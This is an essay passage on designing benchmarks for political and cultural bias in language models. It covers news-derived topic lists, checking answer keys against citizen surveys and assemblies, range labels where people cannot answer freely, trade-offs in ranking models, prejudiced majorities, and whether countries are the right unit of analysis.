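News can help a benchmark builder decide what to ask, even if the builder doesn't trust it for the answers. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, grouped 13,374 American and Chinese news articles by subject and chose 60 political issues from them. They inserted each issue into 100 writing requests, such as a letter to the user's boss or the plot of a novel. With three framings and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts.

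There is no answer key, so Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each response on a five-point scale from wholly favourable to wholly critical of the issue, or as a refusal. Lim and Röttger chose it because its labels best matched human labels on 500 responses. The published results seem to cover 12,000 responses per model, the number that one of the three framings would produce.

All four models wrote more favourably about China-related issues in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3's share of wholly favourable responses rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese, and Llama 3.3's from 7.0% to 16.7%. Readers can learn this without accepting anyone's view of what a model should say about Tibet. However, the results describe only a model's leanings and cannot show whether those leanings match the views of any country's citizens.

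The choice of topics still follows the press. The 30 issues about China came from seven American outlets, including CNN and Fox News, and the 30 about the United States came from Chinese outlets through the search platform China.org.cn. So the list about China includes Tibet, fentanyl and cyber-espionage, and the list about the United States includes Boeing's safety failures, China's report on American human rights and panda diplomacy. Abortion, schools and housing costs appear on neither list. Some of the wording also implies a judgement, such as "the U.S. plan to annex Greenland".

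*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tries to reduce the influence of wording by turning Chinese-language news articles into open-ended questions without names, dates or places. But a program rates the answers for Chinese state propaganda, so someone's definition of propaganda still determines the score.

A builder could reduce the press's control over topics by taking half of them from citizens. Gallup has long asked Americans to name the most important problem facing their country, and a similar open question would work elsewhere. KorNAT already combines topics from news with answers from citizens, so adding citizens' topics would be a small change.

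### Checking the key with citizens

A builder who wants to keep a text-based key can measure how well it represents the public by surveying people on a sample of items rather than all 68,000 in NaVAB. For one country, the builder could draw 200 statements at random and collect 200 answers to each. The 40,000 answers could come from 1,000 people answering 40 statements each. This would estimate q, the share of items on which the source agrees with most citizens, to within about 7 percentage points. If a statement splits the sample almost evenly, the builder should list it as divided, because 200 answers are too few to show which side has the majority.

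This costs about as much as one ordinary opinion survey per country, which can be cheap compared with developing a model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues paid participants $13 an hour, so 1,208 participants would have cost less than $16,000 before fees even if each session had lasted an hour. The expense is a better excuse for a small university team, or in a country where pollsters have to visit people at home, but such a team can still label its sources at very little cost.

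Builders can use a citizens' assembly to check questions that people have hardly thought about. Organisers select a group of a few dozen or more citizens that resembles the population, and the members hear evidence, discuss it and vote. In 2017, 64% of the members of a 99-citizen Irish assembly voted for access to abortion without restriction as to reasons. A year later, 66.4% of voters in a referendum chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The questions were different, so the similar figures are only rough support for the assembly's result. Members vote after studying the subject, so their views may differ from what the public thinks now. Builders who use an assembly should label the key "considered opinion".

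A panel from the country could also throw out bad items before any of this, such as NaVAB's report about the bull-taming ban.

### Where people cannot answer freely

In countries where honest answers are dangerous, a survey can't validate the politically sensitive part of an answer key. The safest choice is to publish an "official position" score and no citizen score for those questions. A builder could still survey people about less sensitive subjects, or use polls from before a ban and print their dates beside the score. A builder could also survey emigrants, but people who leave a country often differ from those who stay.

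A benchmark could also use a range as the label. In China in 2020, between 90% and 94% of people said, when asked directly, that the government works for them, while list experiments gave an estimate of about 65%. A builder could treat any model answer between 65% and 94% as consistent with the evidence and measure only the distance outside that range. A model that agreed 80% of the time would score 0, and one that agreed 50% of the time would score 0.15. This would avoid penalising a model for not repeating what people say out of fear. But the test would be less sensitive, and the truth could still lie outside the range because both methods have errors.

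### Losing the single ranking

Separate scores for government, press, law and citizens make it harder to rank models. Suppose one model agrees with the government on 80% of items and with citizens on 50%, while another scores 60% and 70%. Sorensen and colleagues would call neither an improvement on the other, because each is better on one measure. To rank them, someone has to decide how much each score counts. The first model ranks higher only if agreement with the government counts for more than half the total.

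A single score also depends on a choice of which values to count and how to weight them, but readers can't see that choice. Yao and colleagues give the example of two models that average 71.5 and 69 across several values, where the model with the lower average scores higher on freedom and care. Their platform covers 33 models and lets users choose the values and weights themselves. A company that needs a single score can still use one, provided it publishes the weights.

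Rankings can also depend on which questions a builder includes. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, OpenAI's o4-mini came first on 15 questions about American politics. On the other 45, which covered subjects such as religion and family, it came last when each viewpoint counted in proportion to its number of supporters.

### Prejudiced majorities

Distributional labels, like majority labels, can reward a model for repeating prejudice. If 60% of a country's people think a minority should not hold public office, a model that matches them will say so 60% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest limiting the answers to reasonable ones. But then someone has to decide what is reasonable, and a government could use that power to exclude its critics.

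It is better to keep the survey result and decide separately what a model should do with it. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish learning what people believe from choosing how a system should act on those beliefs. A researcher studying discrimination needs the 60% figure. A developer can use it to find where a chatbot should not follow the majority, and test the chatbot against a list of rights instead.

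Sorensen and colleagues also describe benchmarks that model the members of a "jury" separately and combine their ratings by an explicit rule. Suppose four of five jurors rate an answer 0.9 and the fifth, from a minority, rates it 0.1. The average is 0.74, so a rule that averages the ratings ranks this answer above one that all five rate 0.6. A rule that uses only the lowest rating ranks the second answer higher. Neither rule is neutral, but because the rule is explicit, readers can see which one the builder chose.

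### Is a country the right unit?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, sorted about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents into five types by their personal values. The largest type, "Curious Idealist", includes 37.1% of respondents, and the smallest, "Dynamic Challenger", includes 10.5%. All five types occur across countries, but in different proportions. A benchmark of "French values" would therefore average over people who may have more in common with some Brazilians than with their neighbours.

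The number five shouldn't be taken too literally, because clustering programs produce groups even when people vary continuously, and Zhang and colleagues describe the population as densely connected. But Wightman and colleagues' results suggest the same conclusion, since most of the variation they found was within countries.

National averages can hide errors about the groups within a country. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that swaps these percentages still matches the national average of 50%, so its distance from the country is 0, but its distance from each group is 0.6. Such a model could misrepresent a country's two main religious communities and still get a perfect national score.

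The country is the right unit for laws and government positions, because a state has one criminal code and one foreign ministry. It also suits a company that wants a rough idea of opinion in a market. It is a poor unit for peoples who live in several countries, such as the Kurds, and for languages that several countries share.

A benchmark builder can publish results for groups within a country alongside the national result, but sample size limits which groups can be covered. In a survey of 1,000 people, a minority that makes up 5% of the population would have about 50 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points. The builder would have to interview several hundred more members of that minority or state that the survey has too few of them to describe their views.
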